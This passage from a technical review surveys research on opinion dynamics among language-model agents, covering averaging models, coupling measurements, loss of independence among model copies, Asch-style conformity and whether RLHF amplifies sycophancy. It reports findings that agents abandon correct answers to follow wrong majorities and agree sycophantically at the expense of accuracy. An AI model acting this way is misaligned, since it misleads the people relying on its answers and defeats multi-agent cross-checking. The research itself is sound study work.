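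Disagreement decayed exponentially, as DeGroot's model predicts. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 110 experiments on different networks, the halving time closely followed the formula above. The match partly reflects how well the agents followed instructions, because they knew the weights. When Yazici and colleagues took the numbers out of the prompts, groups ended with twice as much disagreement, 0.165 compared with 0.083.

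But the DeGroot model failed to predict what the agents would agree on. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, its forecasts were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started with a large majority against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups with a large majority in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. The starting opinions mattered much less than the topic and the language model's own leanings on it.

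Some of this drift may arise when agents put their opinions into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the opinion an agent was supposed to express with the one its text conveyed, and reports that GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards and Claude amplified the negative ones. In groups whose agents averaged the opinions they read, errors that leaned in one direction built up over 20 rounds into a confident consensus at the wrong position. Groups whose agents stayed attached to their first opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, drifted much less.

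Averaging should work better on a topic about which the model has no view. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model discussed what kind of person a fictional Noah was. DeGroot's model fitted the discussion among DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, but fitted Mistral Large much less well. In the fitted Friedkin–Johnsen models, agents gave between 82% and 98% of the weight to the group's current opinions, including their own, and the rest to their first opinion. However, the researchers prompted the agents to combine the others' messages with their own views, and a model with 20 adjustable weights can fit five series of 20 rounds fairly easily.

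Some discussions are exceptions to the rule that opinions stay within their starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms, each seeing its own last answer and one neighbour's. The probability they gave to the correct disease repeatedly rose above the highest initial estimate. Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that keeps pulling on its answers.

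Researchers estimated the anchors from two runs and used them to predict a third. For Llama-3.1-70B, these predictions explained 44% of the variation in how answers changed between rounds, compared with about 5% for the classical models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, adding an anchor made the predictions worse than assuming the average change every time. The classical models did better, explaining only about 13%. An agent's first answer may therefore be a poor guide to the belief it will argue from, at least in some language models.

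### Measuring coupling

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) directly measures how strongly an agent's opinion depends on a neighbour's, instead of inferring this coupling from whole discussions. An agent with a given opinion sees a neighbour's opinion and then states its own again. Yang repeated this with the neighbour's opinion at different points on a 0–100 scale and fitted a line to the agent's answers. The slope of that line is the coupling, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion.

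Rewording the prompts barely changed the results, but coupling differed clearly between models, from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two values in the example above. A number not attributed to any neighbour moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did. Coupling therefore seems to reflect how much weight a model gives to any number in its prompt, rather than a specifically social trait.

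The example's end points, near 13 and 87 or 30 and 70, were calculated from the formula, not measured. Yang found that in discussions, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave almost no weight to their first opinion and a great deal to their latest one. Two such agents would behave more like the DeGroot pair and eventually meet in the middle. (The other three models changed their opinions too little for the test to show which opinion they favored.) Agents like Claude or GPT would keep disagreeing only if their network were sparse or a prompt tied them to their original view.

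### Polarization did not appear on its own

None of the five models showed a backfire effect, in which meeting an opponent pushes an agent further from the opponent's view. A strongly opinionated agent facing a hostile neighbour either moved towards the neighbour's view or kept its own. Yang also set up two communities, one starting low on the scale and the other high. When the agents had no special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to 38–55% of its original size. When prompts gave the agents a confirmation bias, the gap grew slightly, to 102–109%.

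Yang calls the second outcome induced polarization, but the communities were already polarized at the start and the prompts mostly preserved this. An earlier experiment in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had a similar result. Ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas wrote and read tweets about a claim, starting with opinions spread evenly from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2). For false claims, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60 without a prompted confirmation bias and to 1.24 with a strong one, so the prompt slowed convergence but did not push opinions further apart.

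Tests of five models on simple rating tasks can't establish that agents never polarize unprompted. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Piao and colleagues in which networked agents did polarize. How the agents are linked also matters. When Cau and colleagues had 100 small Llama agents debate whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship, the agents mostly drifted towards agreeing that it was, but more slowly when like-minded agents were linked mainly to each other. Gemma agents on the same networks kept their original 50–50 split almost unchanged unless they could also see how opinion was divided among their neighbours.

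### One neighbour or a whole group

Coupling to a single neighbour is easy to measure, but for the five frontier models it predicted nearly the reverse of how a group behaves. Yang also measured how far each model moved towards a group whose members wrote out their arguments, and then ran discussions among six agents that could all read one another's messages.

| Model | Coupling to one neighbour's number | Coupling to a group's written arguments | Final spread of opinions |
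|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups, which yielded least to a single number, nearly reached consensus. Opinions within the other three groups stayed far apart. The same division appeared with ten agents, on sparser networks, and with lopsided starting opinions, although the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups got only about halfway to agreement on the sparsest network.

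Written arguments account for part of the difference. A single neighbour's written argument raised GPT-5.5's coupling from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27. But DeepSeek's coupling fell from 0.27 with one written argument to almost zero with a group of them, which is hard to explain with any of the classical models. If an agent averages what it hears, a unanimous group should move it at least as much as one of its members would. Yang suggests that agents react to whether the group agrees as well as to what it says, but did not test this.

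Yang then added 11 open models. Across all 16, models with higher group coupling tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70, 95% interval −0.87 to −0.48). Mixtral-8x22B was a clear exception. It had high group coupling but did not converge. The evidence that models with higher one-to-one coupling tend to have lower group coupling is weaker. The correlation was −0.48 across 15 models, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 7% of the time.

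These experiments are small, with six to ten agents, a few rounds and usually three to five repetitions. One person ran them, so no co-author checked the design or the analysis, though the code and logs are public. Some groups ended 3 to 5 points apart and others about 60 or more, a difference too wide to be noise. The exact coupling values and the proposed explanation deserve less confidence until another team repeats the measurements.

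### Averaging, or restating a belief

When a group of agents reaches consensus, the members may have influenced one another, or each may have returned to the model's default opinion. A single discussion isn't enough to tell which happened, so Yang starts many groups from different average opinions and compares where they finish.

Suppose that, besides its neighbours and its first opinion, each agent feels a pull of strength $\eta$ towards the model's own belief $p$. If all agents are equally influential, the group's average moves from $m_0$ at the start to

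$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa\,p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with a slope of $1-\kappa$. The bias is the distance the average has moved, $\kappa(p - m_0)$. For example, suppose a model's own belief is 2 and three groups start with averages of 20, 50 and 80. If the agents only average, each group finishes where it started, so the slope is 1 and the bias is zero. If they only restate the model's belief, all three groups finish at 2 and the slope is zero.

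The formula for $\kappa$ also implies that agents magnify a shared belief by listening to one another. A pull of 0.1 gives a $\kappa$ of 0.1 when agents ignore one another, but 0.5 when their coupling is 0.8, because each agent also follows neighbours whose opinions are moving the same way.

Yang applied the test to four models and six claims. The table shows the bias in points on the 100-point scale.

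| Model | Remote work, social media, nuclear power, GMO safety | "Vaccines are harmful" | "The Earth is flat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.0 to +1.5 | −28.3 | −46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.2 to +1.0 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.3 to 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

On debatable questions, all four models averaged. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 mostly restated their existing beliefs. For Claude on the flat Earth, the slope was −0.07 and the predicted bias was −46, almost exactly what Yang measured. Yang counts DeepSeek on vaccines, a borderline case, as averaging, even though the reported interval excludes zero.

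The answer to the flat-Earth question lies at the end of the scale, where opinions can move in only one direction. Yang therefore added facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71%). Groups of Qwen agents finished near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, and the edge of the scale can't explain this result. Gemini and DeepSeek groups stayed where they started.

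A group of Gemini agents that starts out believing the Earth is flat will apparently keep believing it, so genuine averaging is not the better result here. The test shows where a consensus came from, but someone still has to judge whether it is right.

Yang presents these results as a correction to Chuang and colleagues, who had attributed consensus among their agents to an inherent bias towards accurate information. Yang argues that they confused averaging on debatable claims with the model's own belief on settled facts, and that their explanation applies only to some models. The point about models is well supported, but the charge of confusion seems unfair, because all 15 topics in the 2023 study had a known true answer and so Chuang and colleagues made no claim about debatable ones. Yang also tested newer models rather than reanalysing the GPT-3.5 discussions.

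The finding that models average their opinions on debatable questions seems to conflict with the drift on Bitcoin and veganism. The models differ, but so does the length of the discussions. If each round moves opinions 2% of the way towards the model's own view, about 90% of the original distance remains after five rounds, but only about 20% after 80. So a bias too small to notice in a short test could determine the outcome of a long discussion.

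### How copies lose their independence

Developers sometimes use several agents as a panel of judges or have them check one another's work, assuming the agents won't all make the same mistake. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps, so they are less independent than they look, and discussion then makes them even less independent.

Fadel and colleagues separated these two effects. They gave 25 agents different occupations and opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, with both sides equally strong at the start. The agents ran on one of three small open models and talked for ten rounds. In a matching solo run, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions. Some of that loss may be due to the prompts, since only the first-round prompt told agents to argue as strongly as their assigned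 position required. The groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on the network, and 98 of 108 groups ended less diverse than their solo counterparts.

In 53 of the 108 evenly balanced groups, every agent that still took a position was on the same side, and in 21 of those 53, all the agents ended at the same extreme. Averaging would have brought the groups to the middle of the scale. About two thirds of the loss had happened by the second round.

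Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of slowing the process. The best one hid who had written each argument, merged near-identical arguments and brought back arguments that had almost disappeared. It also accepted an agent's change of opinion only if the agent made the same change when the order of the arguments was reversed. With this method, no group reached complete consensus, but in 91 of 108 groups the variance still fell by at least half within ten rounds.

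### What agreement is worth

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows why independence matters. Suppose 11 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time, and the odds that a unanimous answer is correct are $(0.7/0.3)^{11}$, or about 11,000 to 1.

Now suppose that on a fraction $c$ of questions all 11 agents give the same answer, because they share the same knowledge or the same misconception, and that they answer independently on the rest. Each agent is still right 70% of the time. The odds that a unanimous answer is correct become

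$$\frac{0.7\,c + (1-c)\,0.7^{11}}{0.3\,c + (1-c)\,0.3^{11}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the odds fall to 2.9 to 1, so a unanimous answer is right only 75% of the time. With $c = 0.5$, it is right 71% of the time, so the ten additional agents add one percentage point to a single agent's accuracy. Independent agents rarely all agree, so when 11 copies do, the most likely reason is that they were not independent on that question. In this simple model, a 9-to-2 vote is far better evidence than a unanimous one, because the two dissenters show that the agents did not share an answer.

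Voting among copies is still useful on average. With $c = 0.5$, the majority is right 81% of the time. But adding more copies can never raise this above 85%, because on some questions they all make the same mistake.

Agents from different developers should share fewer mistakes, but they still share some. Fadel and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' (2025) comparison of more than 350 models, in which models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, and the most accurate models did so most often. They recommend collecting each agent's answer before it reads the others', and treating anything the agents write afterwards as an argument to examine, not as another vote.

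## Following the majority, and whether preference training causes it

An agent that reads other agents' answers before giving its own may adopt the most common one. Many researchers attribute this to preference training. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to agree with whoever it is talking to, including other agents. To test this explanation, researchers first have to separate the effect of preference training from other reasons an agent might change its answer.

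### Four reasons to change an answer

Suppose an agent is asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. On its own, it correctly picks Canberra. It then sees that four other agents picked Sydney, and it switches its answer to Sydney.

The switch could be learning, because other agents' answers are evidence. Say the agent was 90% confident in Canberra, and each of the others is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest. Each vote for Sydney multiplies the odds on Sydney by 0.7/0.3, so after four votes they are

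$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^4 \approx 3.3$$

At odds of 3.3 to 1 in favor of Sydney, an agent that wanted only to be accurate would switch, even though Sydney is wrong. But if the four are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one vote. The odds in favor of Sydney are then about 1 to 4, and the agent should stay with Canberra.

Persuasion works through reasons. One of the four agents might have argued that a country's largest city is usually its capital, and this argument could have been just as persuasive from a single agent. Conformity means adopting a position because others hold it, whatever reasons they offer. A conforming agent would follow four copies of one agent as readily as four independent experts. Sycophancy means agreeing with the person or agent addressed, at the expense of accuracy, and it doesn't require a majority. A sycophantic agent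 would tell someone who believes Australia's capital is Sydney that they are right, then do the same for the next person, who believes it is Canberra.

Psychologists make a related distinction between informational influence, in which people use others' answers to resolve their own uncertainty, and normative influence, in which they go along to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for both. Five showed informational influence. Four also conformed more when the setting included names, and five when it included an evaluation. Neither change makes the others' answers more likely to be right, so informational influence can't easily explain the increase.

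### From Asch to current models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a standard line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. The rate fell to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer.

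Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open models a text version of the line test and eight other tasks, in which seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% of the time if they reasoned first. When told that they belonged to "Group Blue", the models followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green 4.2% of the time. The colours had no connection with accuracy, so an agent that was only learning from the others would have ignored them.

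Other tests have found much higher rates. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports tests of 23 open models on three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, GPQA has multiple-choice questions on difficult science, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers and no options to choose from. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for the one the other agents had given.

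| What the other agents answered | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agents, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Persuasion explains little of this, since adding a reason raised the rates by about 3 points at most (longer arguments might do more). Learning from the other agents' answers probably explains a good part. Models gave way most often on the MMLU subjects they knew least about, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Some of their correct answers were also lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at answers that a model had already kept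 when a single agent contradicted it. When four agents contradicted it, the model still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

The newest commercial models conform too, but only towards answers that are already plausible to them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten others had all chosen the word it picked less often.

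With ten others in the group, the share of answers matching the group rose by 49 points when the group's word was one the model had often written itself. When the model had never written the word, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and did not rise if the meaning was very different. Increasing the number of others from five to ten added less than 3 points. For words the models had often written themselves, the rise ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

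These figures aren't directly comparable with Asch's 32%, because several words could sensibly complete each sentence. Words with a very different meaning are the closest equivalent to his obviously wrong lines, and no model moved towards those by more than 2 points. However, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bellina and colleagues in which models solved simple visual tasks perfectly when alone but gave wrong answers after a group had done so. They followed "scientists" and "judges" more than "kids" and "chatbots", as they would if they were weighing how reliable their sources were.

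### A formula for the pull of the majority

Unlike these questions, matters of opinion often have no correct answer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism" or "cats" and "dogs". In groups of 50 copies of one model, the software repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and, unlike those in the naming game, got no reward for matching the others.

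Let $m$ be the lead of opinion A over opinion B, as a share of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly divided and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so $P$ rises from 0 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbours. $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the larger side. $h$ is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. The agent is undecided when $m = -h$, so if $h = 0.2$, a 60 to 40 majority for B cancels the leaning.

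With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, an agent in an evenly divided group picks A 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, the agent picks A only 8% of the time. In the averaging models of the previous section, agents move part of the way towards their neighbours. Here they have only two options, and a large enough majority can override what they would otherwise choose.

### When a group gets stuck

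A large group stops changing when the share of agents that choose A equals the share that already support it. In terms of $m$, this condition is

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, the equation has three solutions. At $m = 0.98$, nearly everyone supports A, as expected from the agents' leaning. At $m = -0.87$, about 94% support B, and this state is also stable because each agent sees so many others supporting B. The third solution, $m = -0.43$, is a tipping point. If more than about 72% of the group supports B at the start, the group settles on B, even though every agent leans towards A.

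A stronger leaning towards A brings the tipping point and the state dominated by B closer together, until they merge and disappear. They merge where the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ just touches the line $m$, so that the two have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1 and the curve, where it meets the line, has a slope of $\beta(1-m^2)$. Setting these equal gives $m = -\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$, and putting this value back into the condition gives the critical leaning

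$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For $\beta = 2$, this is $0.707 - 0.441$, or about 0.27. A group can stay stuck against its members' leaning whenever $|h|$ is below that. The limit is about 0.14 for $\beta = 1.5$ and 0.43 for $\beta = 3$. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, a group can't get stuck at all.

These states are long-lasting rather than permanent, because a long run of chance choices could eventually free a finite group from them. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95% support for the opinion their members disliked. The groups stayed with that opinion when the formula predicted they would, and otherwise switched to the one they favoured.

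For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where groups can get stuck. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Weaker models generally had fewer such pairs. Gemma groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification, but nearly all those that started with 90% support for biological sex classification kept it. Gemma groups chose "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" from every starting point.

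De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned, meaning that it holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term may suggest more than they measured. It covers a group that prefers pizza but gets stuck on pasta, but not one that freely settles on a harmful opinion. The agents also had little information besides the list of opinions. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some moved a pair into or out of the region where groups can get stuck.

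A temporary minority can also have a lasting effect on groups in this region. The researchers added a minority of agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group could remain on the minority's side afterward, even though no agent remembered the minority. Where the agents' own leaning was strong enough, the group returned to its earlier opinion.

### Larger groups and stronger models

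The evidence on group size is mixed. In an earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, which Dolan also describes, agents choosing between random letters followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, until they could no longer agree. In the formula, agents with no leaning stop forming a lasting majority once $\beta$ falls to 1. The strongest models stayed coordinated in groups of more than a thousand agents.

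In the 2026 experiments, De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three models and three pairs of opinions. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own leaning became weaker. Both changes make it easier for a group to get stuck. These results may differ from earlier ones because the models were newer, because the options had meaning, or because 500 agents are still too few for these models to stop coordinating. No experiment has separated these explanations, so it would be risky to assume either that a very large group will agree or that it will fail to.

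It also isn't clear whether better models conform more. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models followed the majority more strongly than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and size, and more accurate models gave way less often. The tasks may explain why the results differ. A capable model can use its knowledge to resist a wrong answer about chemistry, but knowledge is less help in choosing between cats and dogs, where a capable model may just be better at telling which side has more support.

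### The argument from sycophancy

If the people who judge answers during preference training favour those that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning makes the model agree more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) cites several studies in which some forms of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF. To conclude that preference training makes agents follow the majority, we must also assume that a model trained to agree with users will treat other agents in the same way.

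Supporters of this explanation point to multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, revise their own, and then vote. Developers hoped that agents would catch one another's mistakes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate often made groups of three less accurate. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU questions. Agents changed from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

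Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony before the task. They took debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, and measured how often the agents failed to agree on the right answer by the end. On common-sense questions, pairs of Llama agents failed in 86% of these debates and groups of three failed in 49%. Agents that scored higher for sycophancy also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90.

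That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. Another model assigned the sycophancy scores, following instructions to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a correct answer to join the others is likely to score high on both measures, whatever made it switch. Debate also sometimes helped. Three Qwen agents reached 72% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 66% for one agent. The best teams usually combined agreeable agents with more stubborn ones.

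*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) links following the majority to RLHF more directly. Teams of ten identical agents debated for three rounds, and agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Agents that revised their answers alone did at least as well in every comparison and used less than half as much text. But following the majority often helped individual agents. In the team with the 85.5% rate, agents corrected 19% of their wrong answers and gave up 13% of their correct ones.

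None of these three studies tested a base model, so they can't show that preference training caused the behaviour. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with a prompt that told agents they would earn points only for correct answers. Agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The researchers concluded that sycophancy alone could not explain the failures.

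### Base models give way too

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) made the missing comparison between base and tuned versions of four small models, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They selected questions that both versions answered correctly with high confidence, then measured how often each version, under three kinds of pressure, switched to a wrong answer that other agents agreed on.

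The base models gave way at least as often as the tuned ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Gemma's base model gave way more often than its tuned version, by about 25 percentage points on average. In Qwen, tuning lowered the rate from 92% to 38% under one kind of pressure. Under another, both versions gave way about 5% of the time. Both exceptions came from Mistral, whose base model still gave way in 58% and 96% of cases.

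This is strong evidence that conformity doesn't begin with preference training, at least in models of this size. A base model is trained to continue text written by people, and when several speakers in such text agree on an answer, the next one often agrees too. The base model may therefore conform for a different reason from a tuned model, although Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the wrong answer took over at similar depths in both networks.

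The comparison measured only the combined effect of SFT and preference training, because the tuned models had gone through both. SFT might have made them much more resistant to the majority, and preference training slightly less resistant. The CoopShift team separated the two effects by also testing each model after SFT, but nobody appears to have done the same for conformity.

### Whether RLHF can still make it worse

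Shapira and colleagues prove that RLHF amplifies a sycophantic tendency that the base model already has. The formula behind DPO shows how this can happen, since the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $\exp(r/\lambda)$. (Here $\lambda$ is the penalty strength from the first section, because $\beta$ now stands for the pull of the majority.) If agreeing earns $\Delta$ more reward than disagreeing, then

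$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{disagree})}\; e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false statement 20% of the time before RLHF, agreeing earns 1 point more than disagreeing, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. RLHF then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. A model that never agreed before RLHF would still never agree, because its odds of zero stay zero when multiplied. If judges reward accuracy enough that agreeing earns 1 point less, the rate falls from 20% to about 3%.

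This result is compatible with the comparison of base and tuned models. For example, a base model might conform 60% of the time, its SFT version 40%, and its preference-trained version 50%. Preference training would then have increased conformity, but not back to the base model's level. The two findings may also concern different behaviour. Agreeing with a user can please the person who judges the answer, but nobody in ordinary preference training gains when a model agrees with four other agents about a fact.

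Conformity therefore does not originate in preference training, though some preference data may make it worse. Whether the training increases or reduces conformity probably depends on what the judges reward. Settling this would require putting the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model under the same group pressure, and testing whether the versions that agree more with users also agree more with other agents.

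### Resisting the group without ignoring it

Whatever causes conformity, developers can't simply train or instruct it away, because agents also need to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer when the group was wrong and how often they abandoned a wrong answer when the group was right. The instructions they tested raised the first rate but lowered the second. For instance, an instruction to reflect on the answer raised the rate of keeping correct answers on MMLU by 8 points but lowered the rate of accepting corrections by 15.

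Step-by-step reasoning was a partial exception. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, it improved both rates, by 7 and 10 points. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it led to the same trade-off as the instructions. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the agent new evidence, but it can add little when the answer is a fact the model either remembers or doesn't.

A dissenter also adds evidence. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that one agent arguing for the correct answer lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the majority by 54 to 73 percentage points. In Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the reduction was only 7.5 to 16 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions the model answered confidently, so the dissenter supported an answer the model already knew. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the benefit to what the dissenter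 says rather than to the loss of unanimity. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a dissenter who only stated the correct answer had 80% to 90% of the effect of one who argued for it.

The dissenter's identity can also matter. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, a correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference. When the majority shared the model's group label and the ally did not, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without an ally. Developers who want to protect a group by adding a dissenter also can't guarantee that the dissenter will be right unless they already know the answer. Telling an agent to disagree doesn't solve this, because it will then disagree with correct majorities too.

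## How information spreads among agents

An agent that adopts other agents' answer may then repeat it. In the gossip experiments described earlier, every message went to a log that all agents could read. Most networks have no such log, so a message has to travel from agent to agent, and agents along the way can drop it, pass it to several others or change it.

### Sharing, believing and distorting

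Suppose one agent warns another that version 2 of a software library has a security flaw. Diffusion concerns who receives the warning and who passes it on, while opinion change concerns who believes it. An agent can forward the warning without believing it, or believe it and tell nobody. Distortion is a change in the message, as when "a flaw in version 2" becomes "a flaw in the library".

People often share things they don't believe. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared belief in false claims with willingness to share them in three surveys. The correlation was 0.61 for claims about health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. When language models answered the same questions in the role of each participant, the correlations were 0.93, 0.96 and 0.75. Simulations that replace people with these models will therefore probably miss much of the sharing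 people do for amusement or to show which side they are on.

### Simple and complex contagion

In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough, as with a cold. If each exposure succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ exposures succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 20% for one exposure and 67% for five. In complex contagion, an agent acts only after several contacts have acted, just as many people join a strike only after several people they know have joined. A single link between two distant groups can carry a simple contagion across but usually not a complex one, because the agent at the far end sees only one contact act.

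In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a threshold model in which each person acts once enough others have acted. In the version Duncan Watts studied in 2002, an agent acts once the share of its contacts that have acted reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 18%, an agent with five contacts acts after one of them has (20%), but an agent with six contacts does not (17%).

Watts asked when a handful of first movers can set off a cascade, a spread in which each agent that passes something on makes others more likely to do so. At the start, hardly anyone has two active contacts, so the cascade has to grow through agents that act after one. A tiny start can grow large if

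$$\sum_k q_k\,(k-1)\,F(1,k) > 1$$

$F(1,k)$ is the probability that an agent with $k$ contacts acts after one of them has, and $q_k$ is the share of links that lead to such an agent. One of its contacts has already acted, which leaves $k-1$ to influence. The sum is the average number of agents that each newly active agent prompts to act. If everyone has five contacts and an 18% threshold, the sum is 4 and the cascade spreads. With six contacts each, the sum is zero. Adding links can stop a cascade because each active contact then makes up a smaller share of an agent's contacts.

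A larger start can succeed even where a tiny one fails. Take a large random network in which everyone has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. Let $\rho_0$ be the fraction of agents that start with the post, and $q$ the probability that a random link leads to an agent that ends up sharing it. Then

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

where $3q^2-2q^3$ is the probability that at least two of the agent's other three contacts share. To find the outcome, start with $q = 0$, calculate the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat until $q$ stops changing. If 10% of agents start with the post, $q$ stops at one sixth and about 22% of agents end up sharing. If 12% start with it, $q$ climbs all the way to 1 and everyone shares. The tipping point is at 11.1%.

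### Measuring the response instead of assuming it

Researchers usually have to guess people's thresholds. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a language model the same question hundreds of times to measure how its agents respond. They then tested whether those answers predicted what a whole network would do.

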